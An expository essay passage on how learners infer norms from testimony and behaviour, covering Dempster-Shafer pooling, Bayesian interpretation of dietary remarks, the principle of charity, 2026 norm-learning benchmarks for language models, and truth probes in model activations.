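The *belief* in an answer is the total weight on sets wholly inside it, and its *plausibility* is the total weight on sets compatible with it. "Not required" has a belief of 0.86 and a plausibility of 0.96. "Optional" has a belief of 0, because no remark has singled it out, but its plausibility is also 0.96, and the same is true of "forbidden". These values fairly describe the visitor's state of mind in the evening. A single probability for "optional" would not show whether he had evidence on both sides or none on either.

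The visitor still has to decide whether to take off his shoes. Olson and Forbus count a norm as established if the average of its belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. For "not required" the average is 0.91, so it only just passes. If the visitor had given Demarcus 0.4 instead of 0.3, the average would have fallen to 0.89, and he would have had no established norm. Olson and Forbus chose the threshold arbitrarily and suggest that it could vary between gullible and sceptical learners. They prove that with any threshold above 0.5, the learner never accepts two incompatible norms at once.

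### Certainty and repetition

Dempster's rule breaks the fifth axiom when the learner has no doubt about a speaker. Suppose the visitor trusts Mary completely and gives her remark a weight of 1. The contradiction with Demarcus gets 0.3, the other 0.7 goes to "not required", and dividing by 0.7 turns that weight back into 1. Demarcus's remark has no effect, and it would have none even if his reliability were 0.99.

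Lotfi Zadeh pointed out a stranger consequence in 1984. In a version of his example with shoes, the visitor half-hears two remarks. He gives 0.99 to the first speaker having said "required" and 0.01 to "optional". For the second speaker, he gives 0.99 to "forbidden" and 0.01 to "optional". Only "optional" fits both remarks, so after the division it gets a weight of 1, and he becomes certain of something he thought neither speaker was likely to have said.

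Olson and Forbus fix this by making the learner keep some doubt. If a remark leaves no weight on "don't know", the learner first moves a small amount there, by default 0.1, and shrinks the other weights to match. For the half-heard remarks, "required" and "forbidden" then get 0.47 each, "optional" gets 0.01 and "don't know" gets 0.05. Because "required" and "forbidden" have equal weight, the visitor can't tell which of the two people contradicting each other is right.

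With the default setting, the repair lowers a weight of 1 to 0.9 but leaves a weight of 0.95 alone, because that weight already includes some doubt. As a side effect, a friend whom the visitor trusts completely counts for less than one he trusts at 95%. A smaller default reduction would make this rarer.

Dempster's rule also breaks the fourth axiom. If the visitor combines Mary's remark with itself, his belief rises from 0.9 to 0.99, although he has learned nothing new. Under the modified rule, the learner therefore records which remarks went into each result. When combining two results, he keeps one unchanged if it already includes every remark used in the other. If they have no remark in common, he applies Dempster's rule. If their remarks overlap only in part, the modified rule gives no answer.

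This stops the visitor from counting one remark twice, but if a speaker repeats a remark, the visitor still counts each repetition. Suppose Demarcus shouts at ten customers, and the visitor treats each shout as separate evidence with a reliability of 0.3. The visitor's belief in "required" is then 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97, and it is still 0.77 after he adds Mary's remark. But all ten shouts may have the same cause, Demarcus's fear of his boss. Olson and Forbus recognize that one person could flood the learner with evidence, and they are considering a version that counts only each speaker's latest remark.

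### Is Mary a Flarp?

The visitor infers a norm of the Flarps from Mary's remark using three premises: Mary believes that people needn't wear shoes in public, Mary is a Flarp, and a group believes whatever any of its members believes. The reliability of 0.9 applies only to the first premise, and Olson and Forbus assume the other two.

In their own story, however, Mary has just moved to the island. She may be telling her friend what she has gathered in a few weeks, or what people did where she used to live. Demarcus is presumably a Flarp, but he may be stating the coffee shop's rule for its customers. If so, he and Mary don't disagree, and the visitor was wrong to enter "in public" as the context of both remarks. The visitor can't discover this error by applying Dempster's rule, because he has to fill in the entries first.

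The Catholic expert on Jewish law is harder to model. If he says that his friend must keep separate dishes, the remark is excellent evidence about Jewish law. But the learner could wrongly treat it as evidence of what Catholics believe, or give it a low reliability because he doesn't accept the rule himself. The model includes the probability that a speaker is insincere, but nothing to represent a speaker who sincerely states another group's rules.

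It also has no entry for the people a norm covers, since the first item in a normative belief is the group that holds the belief. "Hindus believe that nobody may eat beef" and "Hindus believe that Hindus may not eat beef" would look the same unless the description of the behaviour included the eater's religion. Children who infer from scoldings whom a norm covers have to distinguish these two beliefs.

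Olson and Forbus also deliberately leave out one kind of inference. If a population believes that harming people is forbidden, and war involves harm, the learner doesn't conclude that the population thinks war is forbidden, because people often fail to draw such conclusions. This omission makes sense for predicting what people will say, but it makes the model less useful to someone who wants to know what their norms require, as the Orthodox friend did when he asked about his dishes.

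### Which rules does the guest mean?

The visitor needs a way to work out which norm system a remark is based on, and ordinary probabilities can provide one. The example below is invented, and neither the method nor the numbers come from Olson and Forbus.

A hotel cook hears a new guest say "I should not eat pork". She considers four norm systems he might mean. Years of reading dietary forms have given her a rough idea of how common each system is among guests who turn down a dish. She also estimates how likely a guest would be to choose those words if he had each system in mind. Following Bayes' rule, she multiplies the two numbers for each system, then divides each product by their sum, 0.25.

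| Norm system | At first | Chance of "I should not eat pork" | After that remark | Chance of adding "or prawns" | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muslim law | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Jewish law | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Vegetarianism | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Medical advice | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Medical advice was the most likely explanation before he spoke. Its probability falls to 0.16 because few patients describe a low-fat diet by naming pork. The probability of vegetarianism falls further, even though it forbids pork, because a vegetarian would normally have said "meat".

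In an online discussion of how machines could learn norms, one commenter illustrated this kind of reasoning with the word game Codenames. A player who hears the clue "blue" might think of "sky" and "water", but a partner who meant those could have said "weather". So the partner probably meant "sky" and "sapphire".

When the guest adds "or prawns", the cook repeats the calculation, starting from the updated probabilities. Jewish law forbids prawns and most Muslim authorities allow them, so Jewish law is now more probable than Islamic law as the source of the guest's "should". A halal lamb curry with yoghurt, which was a good guess after the first remark, is now a bad one because Jewish law forbids eating meat with milk.

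She wouldn't have to work this out if the guest said "I keep kosher". Researchers have modelled how people tell an artificial agent what they want, comparing instructions about what to do with descriptions of what is valuable. Instructions work better when the agent has little freedom, and descriptions work better when it will have to act independently. Similarly, "no pork, please" is enough for a waiter serving one dish, but a cook planning a week of dinners needs to know that the guest keeps kosher.

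The cook's result can also serve as an extra premise in Olson and Forbus's argument. After the first remark, the chance that the guest means Muslim law is 0.60. If the cook thinks he is 90% likely to be sincere, and his sincerity is independent of which law he means, she can assign 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54 to "Muslims believe that pork is forbidden to them" and the remaining 0.46 to "don't know". The expert on Jewish law is then no longer a problem, as long as she estimates separately which system a speaker means and whether he reports it honestly.

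Olson and Forbus would object to the first column. Their objection is weaker here than on the island, because the cook can count dietary forms. A more serious weakness is that she must already know the four systems. To put 0.5 beside Jewish law and 0.05 beside Muslim law, she had to know the rule on prawns in each. The visitor to the Flarps doesn't know the groups or their rules and would have to learn both together. The list may also be incomplete. Many Seventh-day Adventists avoid both pork and shellfish, but they have no row, so the cook will attribute an Adventist's words mainly to Jewish law.

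### Interpreting people so that they are right

A learner who doesn't know the systems in advance might start by assuming that people mostly speak the truth, and look for meanings that make most of their statements true. Philosophers call this the *principle of charity*. A missionary who hears islanders say a word whenever it rains will guess that it means "rain", because otherwise the islanders would be wrong all the time.

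A proposal of this kind grew out of the work of Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher. In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Demski asks what it would take for a machine to learn correct behaviour, and his main example is how children learn a language. Children hear many mistakes, but they learn correct usage and not just common usage. Nobody can give them a complete list of the rules, and no text or teacher is always right. Demski concludes that a learner must be able to doubt and reinterpret any piece of feedback. For example, people say "weird" to mean "unusual" and sometimes to mean "bad", and a learner might discover that someone's feedback gets worse just before lunch. Demski's first design could not reinterpret feedback, which he considered its most significant problem.

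A later post on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety, offers a mechanism. The interpreter starts with several hypotheses about what the speaker's remarks mean and a probability for each. Separately, it has beliefs about the world. The speaker counts as the authority on what he means, so a good hypothesis is one on which his remarks about his own meaning come out true. The interpreter then proceeds as follows:

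1. It takes one remark and reads it as the hypothesis says. It reads the speaker's other remarks according to the average of all the hypotheses.
2. It calculates how likely it is, on that reading, that what the speaker says about his own meaning is correct.
3. It does this for every remark and multiplies the results, which gives the hypothesis a score.
4. It multiplies each hypothesis's probability by its score, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and starts again from the first step.

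In the post's example, two hypotheses start at 50% each. On hypothesis A, the speaker has probably said that it is cold and that his reports are always true. On hypothesis B, he has probably said that it is raining and that his reports are true 60% of the time. The interpreter gives cold a 10% chance and rain a 30% chance. The probability of A falls to 37% after one round, 28% after two, and eventually to zero. B becomes more probable because rain is more likely than cold and because, on B, the speaker makes a more modest claim about how often his reports are true.

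The procedure doesn't change the probabilities if the guest says only "I should not eat pork." He hasn't said anything about what he means, so he can't be wrong about it under any hypothesis. If he adds, "What I say about my diet is always true," the procedure keeps only the hypotheses that make the pork remark true. Muslim law, Jewish law and vegetarianism all remain possible if the cook assumes that he belongs to whichever group's rules he means. Charity can exclude good manners if his host has already put a chop on his plate, but it leaves vegetarianism twice as likely as Jewish law, as it was before he spoke. The Bayesian cook did better because she also asked why he had said "pork" instead of "meat".

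### A guest who is wrong about his own religion

Interpreting a speaker charitably can also do harm. For example, a Jewish guest might come from a family that never bought pork but served prawns at every wedding. He tells the cook, "Prawns are allowed," and adds, "I'm never wrong about what's allowed." He means that Jewish law allows prawns, but it forbids them.

Suppose the cook thinks there is a 95% chance that he means Jewish law and a 5% chance that he means Muslim law. She also thinks there is a 2% chance that Jewish law allows prawns and a 90% chance that Muslim law does. The second remark means the same under both hypotheses, so only the first changes their relative probabilities. After one round, the probabilities are proportional to 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045, so the probability that he means Jewish law drops from 95% to 30%. After a second round, it is below 1%.

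The cook heard nothing new between the rounds, so this is the rumination that Olson and Forbus's fourth axiom rules out. The post defends quick certainty by arguing that the procedure treats the remarks as everything the speaker will ever say. An interpreter that expects more remarks should run the procedure for each possible future and average the results. The cook would then become certain more slowly, but this wouldn't help her if the guest kept repeating himself.

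The post also argues that the correct interpretation is stable, and that an interpreter that starts close enough to it will reach it. Here, starting at 95% wasn't close enough, and nothing short of complete certainty would be, because every round favours Muslim law by 45 to 1. The argument assumes that speakers describe themselves accurately, but this guest overrates his own knowledge.

If neither known religion fits, an interpreter with enough hypotheses can invent a system that forbids pork, allows prawns and is followed only by the guest. Then the guest can never be mistaken about his own group's rules, because whatever he says becomes the rule. The same method would make Jim and Yör both right about the stabbing, each by his own norms. Using it would settle the dispute over contextualism in advance, when an interpreter ought to find out from the two men whether they mean different standards.

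One remedy is to expect some mistakes. Suppose the cook ignores the boast, assumes that people are right about such rules nine times in ten, and counts the remark about prawns once. The chance that the guest would make that remark is 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 if he means Jewish law, and 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.82 if he means Muslim law. The probability that he means Jewish law falls only from 95% to 73%, and the most likely explanation is that he means Jewish law but is wrong about prawns. The post's procedure can also allow for mistakes, as hypothesis B did, but only if the speaker can be read as admitting to them.

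The cook can also be charitable to the community instead of the individual. In 1979 the philosopher Tyler Burge argued that what a speaker means by a word can depend on how other people use it, as well as on what he believes it means. Burge's patient who complains of arthritis in his thigh is mistaken about arthritis, which affects joints, rather than using a private word for a different illness. If the cook works out what "allowed" means in Jewish homes from rabbis, cookbooks and a few hundred observant guests, one man's wedding prawns will hardly change the result. Olson and Forbus's method of pooling testimony suits this task, once someone has sorted the speakers into groups. The cook could also reasonably give a low starting probability to any norm system with only one known follower. Neither remedy should be absolute, because reformers sometimes start with one follower.

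Demski later adopted a theory of meaning that suggests another approach. *Teleosemantics!* proposes that a symbol means whatever something has optimised it to reflect accurately. A map of Paris with a street in the wrong place is still a map of Paris, because the mapmaker was trying to depict Paris accurately. If the guest's parents were trying to teach him Jewish law, his remark about prawns is a false claim about Jewish law. If they had long since stopped caring what rabbis thought and were teaching him how their family eats, it may be a true claim about the family's practice.

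How he responds to a correction may show the cook which rules he meant. If she tells him prawns aren't kosher and he puts down his fork, he meant Jewish law. If he shrugs and says his family has always eaten them, he may have meant his family's rules, or he may have meant Jewish law and decided to eat the prawns anyway.

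## AI newcomers look for a community's hidden rule

The visitor among the Flarps at least hears people talk about shoes. Many rules go unmentioned until somebody breaks one, and even then the only response may be a frown or silence. In 2026 two overlapping teams, both including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, tested whether language models can work out such a rule from how a community behaves. Both teams used arbitrary rules so that a model could not succeed by relying on customs described in its training data.

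### A red cross for every mistake

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, put the models in a simulated café, a grid of squares shared by six to ten agents in orange, green or blue shirts. The language model controls one agent, the newcomer, and simple route-planning programs control the others. The newcomer has two goals, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving by a door. One hidden rule is in force, out of 50 in four families:

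- Access rules (12) limit where agents may go. For example, nobody may leave by the left door.
- Procedure rules (11) limit how or when they may move, such as only on even-numbered turns.
- Coordination rules (16) fix the shape of the queue at the counter, which may have to zigzag.
- Allocation rules (11) divide up doors, seats and space. For example, at most two agents may stand in a marked zone.

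Each test has a learning phase and a trial phase:

1. The newcomer spends 200 turns in the café. Nothing stops it from breaking the rule, but if it does, a red cross marks it for one turn and it loses 20 points, as much as it earns for both goals together. Other agents get crosses too, and at least one of them ignores the rule, so there are violations to watch.
2. On each turn, the model writes down its current guess at the rule and how confident it is. It has a record of the last ten turns and of up to five earlier ones that involved a cross.
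3. The researchers then freeze the last guess. For each rule, the newcomer plays three new episodes in the café and three in another place, such as a bank or a library, for a total of 300.
4. An episode counts as a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the rule once.

In the trial episodes, the shortest route always breaks the rule, so a route planner that ignored the rules reached every goal but had no joint successes. Standing still doesn't work either, yet after a million turns of training on each rule, two simpler learning programs waited on more than half of their turns and succeeded in only 8% and 13% of the café episodes.

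The table gives joint success in per cent. The four family columns are for the café.

| Newcomer | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All, café | All, other places |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| Ministral-3-8B (best small model) | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 4.0 |
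| People (best result per rule) | 100 | 100 | 88 | 67 | 88 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule doubled its score, so most of its difficulty was in finding the rule. Fifty people each tried two rules from a selection of 25, and only the best result for each rule counted, so the human figures show that people can solve the task but not how well they usually do.

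### Learning from other agents' crosses

The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then hardly at all, although the models kept breaking the rule and getting crosses. A guess improved most after the newcomer's own cross and less after somebody else's. Watching agents do permitted things made almost no difference. GPT-5.6 Sol once guessed that agents must not move within six squares of anyone from another group. It kept this guess for 56 turns while other agents made 173 such moves without getting a cross, and dropped it only when it got a cross itself. Human participants mostly said they had relied on watching others, or on both kinds of evidence equally.

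The set-up may explain part of the difference. The model's text input includes a notice when the newcomer gets a cross, and the record of past turns notes whether the newcomer got one. Crosses on other agents appear as marks in the picture of the café, where a model can more easily miss them.

Training didn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a small model to judge whether another agent's move broke the rule, and its accuracy on new rules rose from 53% to 80%, but it had no joint successes in the full test. A version also trained to choose its own moves had a joint success rate of 13.7%, but it, too, hardly revised its guesses after watching others.

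A newcomer can also score well while holding false beliefs about the rules. Claude Opus 5 often guessed four or more rules by the end of the learning phase, and 43% of all the rules it wrote down were made up, such as rules that agents had to avoid certain squares. A newcomer that walks around a harmless square loses a turn or two and can still succeed.

### A different door for each shirt

Seven of the allocation rules depend on an agent's group. Three assign each shirt colour its own door, three assign each colour its own seating area, and one forbids different groups from sharing a zone. These rules most resemble a dietary law that binds only some people.

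Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for the seven group rules, but the totals limit what those scores could be. Each rule had three café episodes, so the group rules account for 21 of the 33 allocation episodes and the other four rules for 12. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 16 of the 33, so at least 4 of its successes were in group-rule episodes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 10, so it solved fewer than half of the group-rule episodes and possibly none.

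The newcomer wears each colour once in every set of three trial episodes, so it has to know which door is right for each of the three groups. An agent in a green shirt can't learn the right door for orange from its own crosses. It has to watch agents in orange, which the models did badly. A Hindu child in Gujarat is in the same position, because she can't learn whether Muslims may eat beef from what happens to her when she eats it.

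The comparison with beef is still loose, because none of the seven rules applies to only one group. The café also has only one community, whose hidden rule applies to every agent and stays the same when the newcomer moves to the bank or the library. A newcomer is therefore right to assume that what it learned in one place holds in the next, whereas outside the simulation rules often differ from place to place.

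Children seem to allow for this. According to *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms*, by middle childhood they quickly infer how people behave in a new setting and apply that only there. Neither team ran a similar test on AI, which would send the newcomer back and forth between two cafés with different rules.

### Saying "gramblix" to join the conversation

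In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), two agents who know a hidden rule about language discuss difficult exam questions with a weaker newcomer. If the newcomer's message obeys the rule, they share their reasoning, which helps it answer correctly. If it doesn't, they reply only "No response." The 48 rules include adding a lightning-bolt emoji, staying under 30 words, beginning with the invented word "gramblix" and writing "drendal" instead of "and". Over 50 questions, the newcomer mostly watches at first, then gradually takes part more.

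A newcomer that had only a memory of its last ten discussions failed to learn the rules, even with a version of Claude Sonnet behind it. The researchers then added a *normative module*, an extra step in which a model edits the newcomer's draft to fit the community before anyone else sees it. They tried four designs:

- Direct Edit rewrites the draft to match transcripts of the other agents, without ever stating a rule.
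- Infer + Edit first summarises the rule in a sentence or two, then applies it.
- Contrastive compares the other agents' messages with those for which the newcomer was refused.
- Theory of Mind keeps a record of what each of the other agents seems to believe the rule is, and of how strongly that agent enforces it.

Direct Edit worked best, obeying the rule 61% of the time. The model inside the module mattered even more than the design. Across the four designs, Gemma 4 31B averaged 69%, while Qwen3 8B and GPT-5 Nano averaged about 35%. The modules easily added a symbol but struggled to use a word an exact number of times. With Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B obeyed the rule about beginning with "gramblix" 62% of the time but the same rule about "zorbax" less than 2% of the time, which suggests that the modules were often not learning rules.

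Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need some explicit machinery for learning norms. But the newcomer that relied on memory also received less information. Its instructions didn't mention a rule and only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others wouldn't engage. Three of the modules were told that the community followed a hidden rule, and Direct Edit was told to imitate. The newcomer that relied on memory may have failed because it wasn't looking for a rule, which would be a simpler failure to fix.

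### Copying what nobody enforces

Wynn and colleagues also gave the established agents personal habits that nobody enforced. In one run, the real rule was to include a lightning bolt, while the habits were to include a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning bolt, but the rule it wrote also included the three habits. In general, the better a module followed the real rule, the more habits it copied. The two designs that take refusals into account copied somewhat fewer.

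Copying all four marks is a reasonable strategy when it takes no extra effort. A message with all four gets an answer every time, whether the community requires one mark or four. Because the result is the same either way, the newcomer can't tell the rule from the habits. To find out whether the star is required, it would have to leave the star out once and risk a refusal.

The researchers therefore added a downside to copying by limiting the newcomer to 200 words and giving the other agents long-winded habits, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Children also copy pointless actions, apparently because they take them for norms, but they copy fewer when doing so has a downside. The models didn't become more selective. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model in the earlier tests, both correct answers and compliance with the rule fell by more than half.

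A similar test in the café went better. Li and colleagues took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, such as pausing on every second turn. The model still solved six of them perfectly. On one of the others, where the rule forbade a door, it interpreted the pauses as agents queueing and giving way to each other. The test favoured the model, though, because these were its eight best rules.

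### How to tell a rule from a habit

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, take a more principled approach. They propose that people explain each other's actions by individual desires and by norms, which affect everyone in the same setting. If many people with different tastes all do the same inconvenient thing, a shared norm is a better explanation than a coincidence of desires.

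Suppose a newcomer to a town watches people choose lunch in a canteen where the pork looks best. At first, she thinks the town is as likely as not to have a rule against pork. Each diner has a 0.95 chance of passing over the pork if there is a rule and a 0.4 chance if there isn't (the numbers are made up). After each diner chooses, she updates the odds by Bayes' rule, as the hotel cook did.

- Five diners pass over the pork. The odds in favour of a rule become (0.95 / 0.4)⁵, or about 76 to 1.
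- A sixth diner takes it. That has a chance of 0.05 with a rule and 0.6 without, so the odds drop to about 6 to 1.
- Somebody tells the sixth diner off. If the chance of that is 0.5 with a rule and 0.02 without, the odds rise to about 157 to 1.

Suppose that everyone also drinks tea. If nearly everyone in town would drink tea anyway, they are about as likely to drink it without a rule as with one, so the newcomer learns almost nothing from seeing them do it. No one scolds the man who drinks water, either. This is how the method separates a habit from an enforced norm. The method depends on what people would have done without a rule, so it can go wrong when neighbours share a taste. If the whole town grew up finding pork disgusting, the five diners' choices are no evidence of a rule, and the newcomer should rely on the scolding.

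Tan and Ong compared this kind of reasoning with the judgements of 200 Americans. In one story, Bailey leaves a tray on the table in a restaurant and Casey may ask for it to be returned. In the other, Avery drops paper in the street and Darcy may object. As in the canteen, participants thought a norm less likely after the violation and more likely again after the objection. The model's predictions had a correlation with these judgements of 0.94 for the tray and 0.93 for the litter. A version of the model with desires but no norms did just as well on the tray but fell to 0.77 on the litter, so only the litter story gives much reason to think that people reason about both desires and norms. Before seeing anyone act, many participants were already sure that the norms existed.

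People need little evidence of this kind to infer a norm. In the first experiment of *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms*, one group member's behaviour was enough for participants to think a norm more likely than not to exist, as long as nobody else broke it.

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built a program that learns a community's rules by watching its members. It observes three experienced agents in a simulated world with apple orchards and a river that gets dirty. Up to five of 68 candidate rules are in force, and nobody is punished for breaking a rule. For each candidate, the program works out how the agents would plan their moves if they were following it, and compares this with what they do. After 300 steps with five rules in force, it had accepted 83% of the real rules, whereas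 learning by trial and error can take millions of steps.

The program also accepted about two wrong rules for every right one. Some merely overlapped with real rules, since a rule about a river that is 30% dirty also covers one that is 40% dirty. Others were wrongly inferred from regularities in behavior, such as a rule that agents must not move when the river was more than 55% dirty. The cleaner never let the river get that dirty, so nobody had had the chance to move. A newcomer who has never seen anyone in a town eat pork could likewise decide that the town forbids it, when no shop there sells any. Seeing whether anyone is scolded would help in such cases, and Oldenburg and Tan note that their framework could include punishment as evidence.

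Some of their rules bind only one role, such as the rule that cleaners must clean the river once it is 30% dirty, and these were harder to pass on. In a simulation where new agents replaced old ones, a ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Role-specific duties sometimes died out even when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to learn from. The program had an advantage over a child in learning these duties, because its list of candidate rules already included the role each duty applied to.

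### A visitor at a school canteen

None of these learners hears anyone say "should". The agents in the café only move and wait. The agents in the discussions talk about exam questions, and if the newcomer asks what it has done wrong, it gets the same "No response." until it happens to obey the rule. *SCENE* (2026), which tests newcomers in group chats, is closer to ordinary speech, but the newcomer still has to find the group's own rule. In one example, a group of friends prefers a joke to sympathy when one of them has bad news. A newcomer who sympathises has to notice that the others ignore its sympathy or turn the matter into a joke.

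Suppose an agent that passes all these tests works in the canteen of a Jewish school. It has seen what people eat and whom they scold, and has correctly concluded that nobody there may eat pork. A visiting Muslim teacher says, "I should not eat pork." In the tests, the agent only had to find the local rule, so it may well think that she is repeating the school's rule. It offers her chicken cooked in kosher wine, which the school allows but her religion doesn't. She has broken no rule and nobody has scolded her, so the skills that the agent practised in the café don't help it work out which rule she means.

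The agent would also learn little about who accepts the rule. A pupil who brings no pork to school because he believes in Jewish law behaves there just like one who only wants to avoid trouble.

A model that does badly in the café could still serve the teacher well. It has probably read a great deal about Jewish and Islamic law but nothing about zigzag queues, and it can ask her whether she avoids wine. Oldenburg and Tan suggest combining this kind of knowledge with learning from observation. A language model turns a remark into probabilities for different rules, and a Bayesian learner then updates them by watching what people do. The teacher's remark would fit several norm systems, as the hotel guest's did. If she then turned down the chicken in wine and took a halal lamb chop from her own lunch box, Islamic law would become by far the best guess.

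## One sentence in a sermon, a novel and a diet guide: what surrounding text tells a language model

The agent in the school canteen could watch the teacher eat and ask her about wine. During training, a language model usually has only the words around a remark. Developers train such a model mainly by making it predict the next word of existing texts, over and over. Here are three invented passages that it might have to continue:

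- From a sermon: "After Friday prayers, a colleague offered me a sausage roll. I should not eat pork."
- From a novel: "'I should not eat pork,' said Yusuf. He checked that his uncle had gone and took a second sausage."
- From a diet guide for people with high cholesterol: "Copy this list and stick it on your fridge. I should not eat pork."

To continue the sermon well, the model has to infer that "should" rests on Islamic law, that the preacher accepts that law and that it covers his listeners. He may well mention wine next. In the novel, Yusuf means the same law but is breaking it, so the next sentence is more likely to be about his uncle's return than about a salad. In the diet guide, "I" refers to any reader who copies the list, not to the author, and the next item is more likely to be about butter than about prayer.

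A model can get some of this from word associations, since "cholesterol" makes "butter" more likely. But a model that relied only on associations would predict that Yusuf refuses the sausage.

The model can do all this without settling whether anyone should eat pork. In training, the penalty for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose a novelist has a Jewish guest say, wrongly, "By our law, prawns are allowed." A model that gave "allowed" a probability of 0.9 gets a penalty of 0.11. A model that gave it 0.1, because Jewish law forbids prawns, gets 2.3. Training therefore favors predicting the guest's mistake. Information about the actual law still helps with prediction, because the guest's rabbi may correct him on the next page.

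What a speaker is doing matters as well as what she believes. *Assertion and Belief* (2026) estimates the probability that a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters assigns to a speaker asserting a claim in various situations. The probability is 0 if she knows that the claim is false, but 0.26 if the claim is false and she is reading aloud.

### A learner that can ask whether two expressions match

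If people mostly say true things, perhaps a learner could still work out what sentences mean from enough text. In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that it couldn't, because text alone doesn't connect words to anything else. One reply was that programmers write assertions into their code, such as "x = 3; assert x == 3", which indirectly show what the code means. *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues, 2021) tested this reply mathematically.

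In their set-up, every expression has a value in a context, which is the text to its left and right. The learner may put questions to an *assertion oracle*, which always answers correctly whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. This is more help than any real collection of texts provides. The learner succeeds if it can do the following for every expression in the language:

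1. It turns each expression into a stored representation, after a finite number of questions to the oracle.
2. A second program then receives two of these representations and a context. Without asking the oracle anything, it must say whether the two expressions have the same value there.

A language is *strongly transparent* if each expression has the same value wherever it occurs. In simple arithmetic, for example, "2+6" is 8 in any sum. Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can always succeed with such a language. For "2+6", the learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals "2+6", and stores the position of the first match. The search always ends because it eventually reaches "2+6" itself. Searching for "8" leads to the same first match, so the second program can tell that the two expressions are equal by comparing their stored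 positions.

Their negative result uses short computer programs that print whether a number n is less than M. Each program contains the value of n, but M is a fixed, possibly infinite number that no program reveals. The learner has to tell whether "n is less than M" has the same value as "True". Suppose it tries n = 5, 80 and 1,000, and the oracle answers each time that the values match. These answers fit both an infinite M and M = 1,001, but the two differ at n = 1,001. However many questions the learner asks, some finite M fits all the answers but makes the values differ at a larger n, so no learner can succeed for every M. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a cryptographic key, because anyone who knows it can run all the programs easily.

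The result depends on n having no upper limit. If n can't exceed a million, the learner can find M, or establish that it is out of range, in about 20 questions by repeatedly halving the range.

### Is an unstated norm system like the hidden number?

This paragraph applies Merrill and colleagues' argument to norms, which they don't discuss. "I should not eat pork" is not strongly transparent, because it can have the same truth value as "Islamic law forbids me pork" in the sermon and a different one in a note on a Lutheran's fridge. But that alone doesn't make it unlearnable. A Python variable also changes its value from program to program, and a reader can usually find the line that sets it. In the sermon, the words "Friday prayers" similarly indicate that "should" refers to Islamic norms.

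When a passage gives no such clue, the resemblance to M is closer. But there are usually only a few candidates, and a further remark can narrow them down, as "or prawns" did for the hotel cook.

The hard case returns if a single unstated standard lies behind every moral "should", as invariantists believe, just as M is the same in every program. Suppose one possible standard forbids eating animals and another forbids killing them for food. The two yield the same verdict on every slaughtered pig in every book, but different verdicts on eating a pig that died of old age. A learner could read a million correct verdicts about slaughtered pigs without finding out which standard is right.

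But people have read even fewer verdicts, and they too would fail the theorem's requirement that the learner never make a mistake. Texts also contain reasons, which the oracle never gives. If a vegetarian writes that her objection is to the slaughter, a reader has some evidence about whether she would object to eating the pig that died of old age. But writers, unlike the oracle, are sometimes wrong, joking or speaking for somebody else's religion. Merrill and colleagues don't claim to have proved anything about natural language, and their result doesn't predict how well a present-day model will continue the sermon.

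### How a truth probe works

Predicting text well might lead a model to keep track of which statements are true, even if it writes something false. Researchers look for this in the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each word after each layer of processing. A *truth probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to sort statements into true and false.

One way to build a probe is to run several hundred simple true and false statements through the model, such as "The capital city of France is Paris" and the same sentence with "Rome". The researcher then subtracts the average activity for the false statements from the average for the true ones. If the activity consisted of two numbers instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. The difference, (2, −1), is the *truth direction*. Multiplying each average by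 it, number by number, and adding the results gives 5 for true and 0 for false. A new statement with activity (2.5, 1) scores 4, which is closer to 5 than to 0, so the probe classes it as true.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tests how such scores change when other sentences come first. In one example, the question is whether New York's shortest days are in December or June, and the preceding text says that December is in winter there. With one probe on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, answers scored 0.50 on average with nothing before them. The average rose to 0.78 after sentences that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after sentences that contradicted it.

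Those changes make sense, but irrelevant text also moved the same probe's score. Unrelated sentences moved it about 90% as far as relevant ones did, and strings of random characters moved it slightly further than relevant sentences did. Training the probe on answers with sentences before them reduced these errors to a little over half their original size. A remark about the weather at the start of the sermon might therefore change the probe's score for "I should not eat pork" as much as the mention of Friday prayers does.

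Still, the direction plays a causal role. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activity for a supporting sentence towards "false", the conclusion's score fell by about ten percentage points.

### Why predicting text could produce a truth signal

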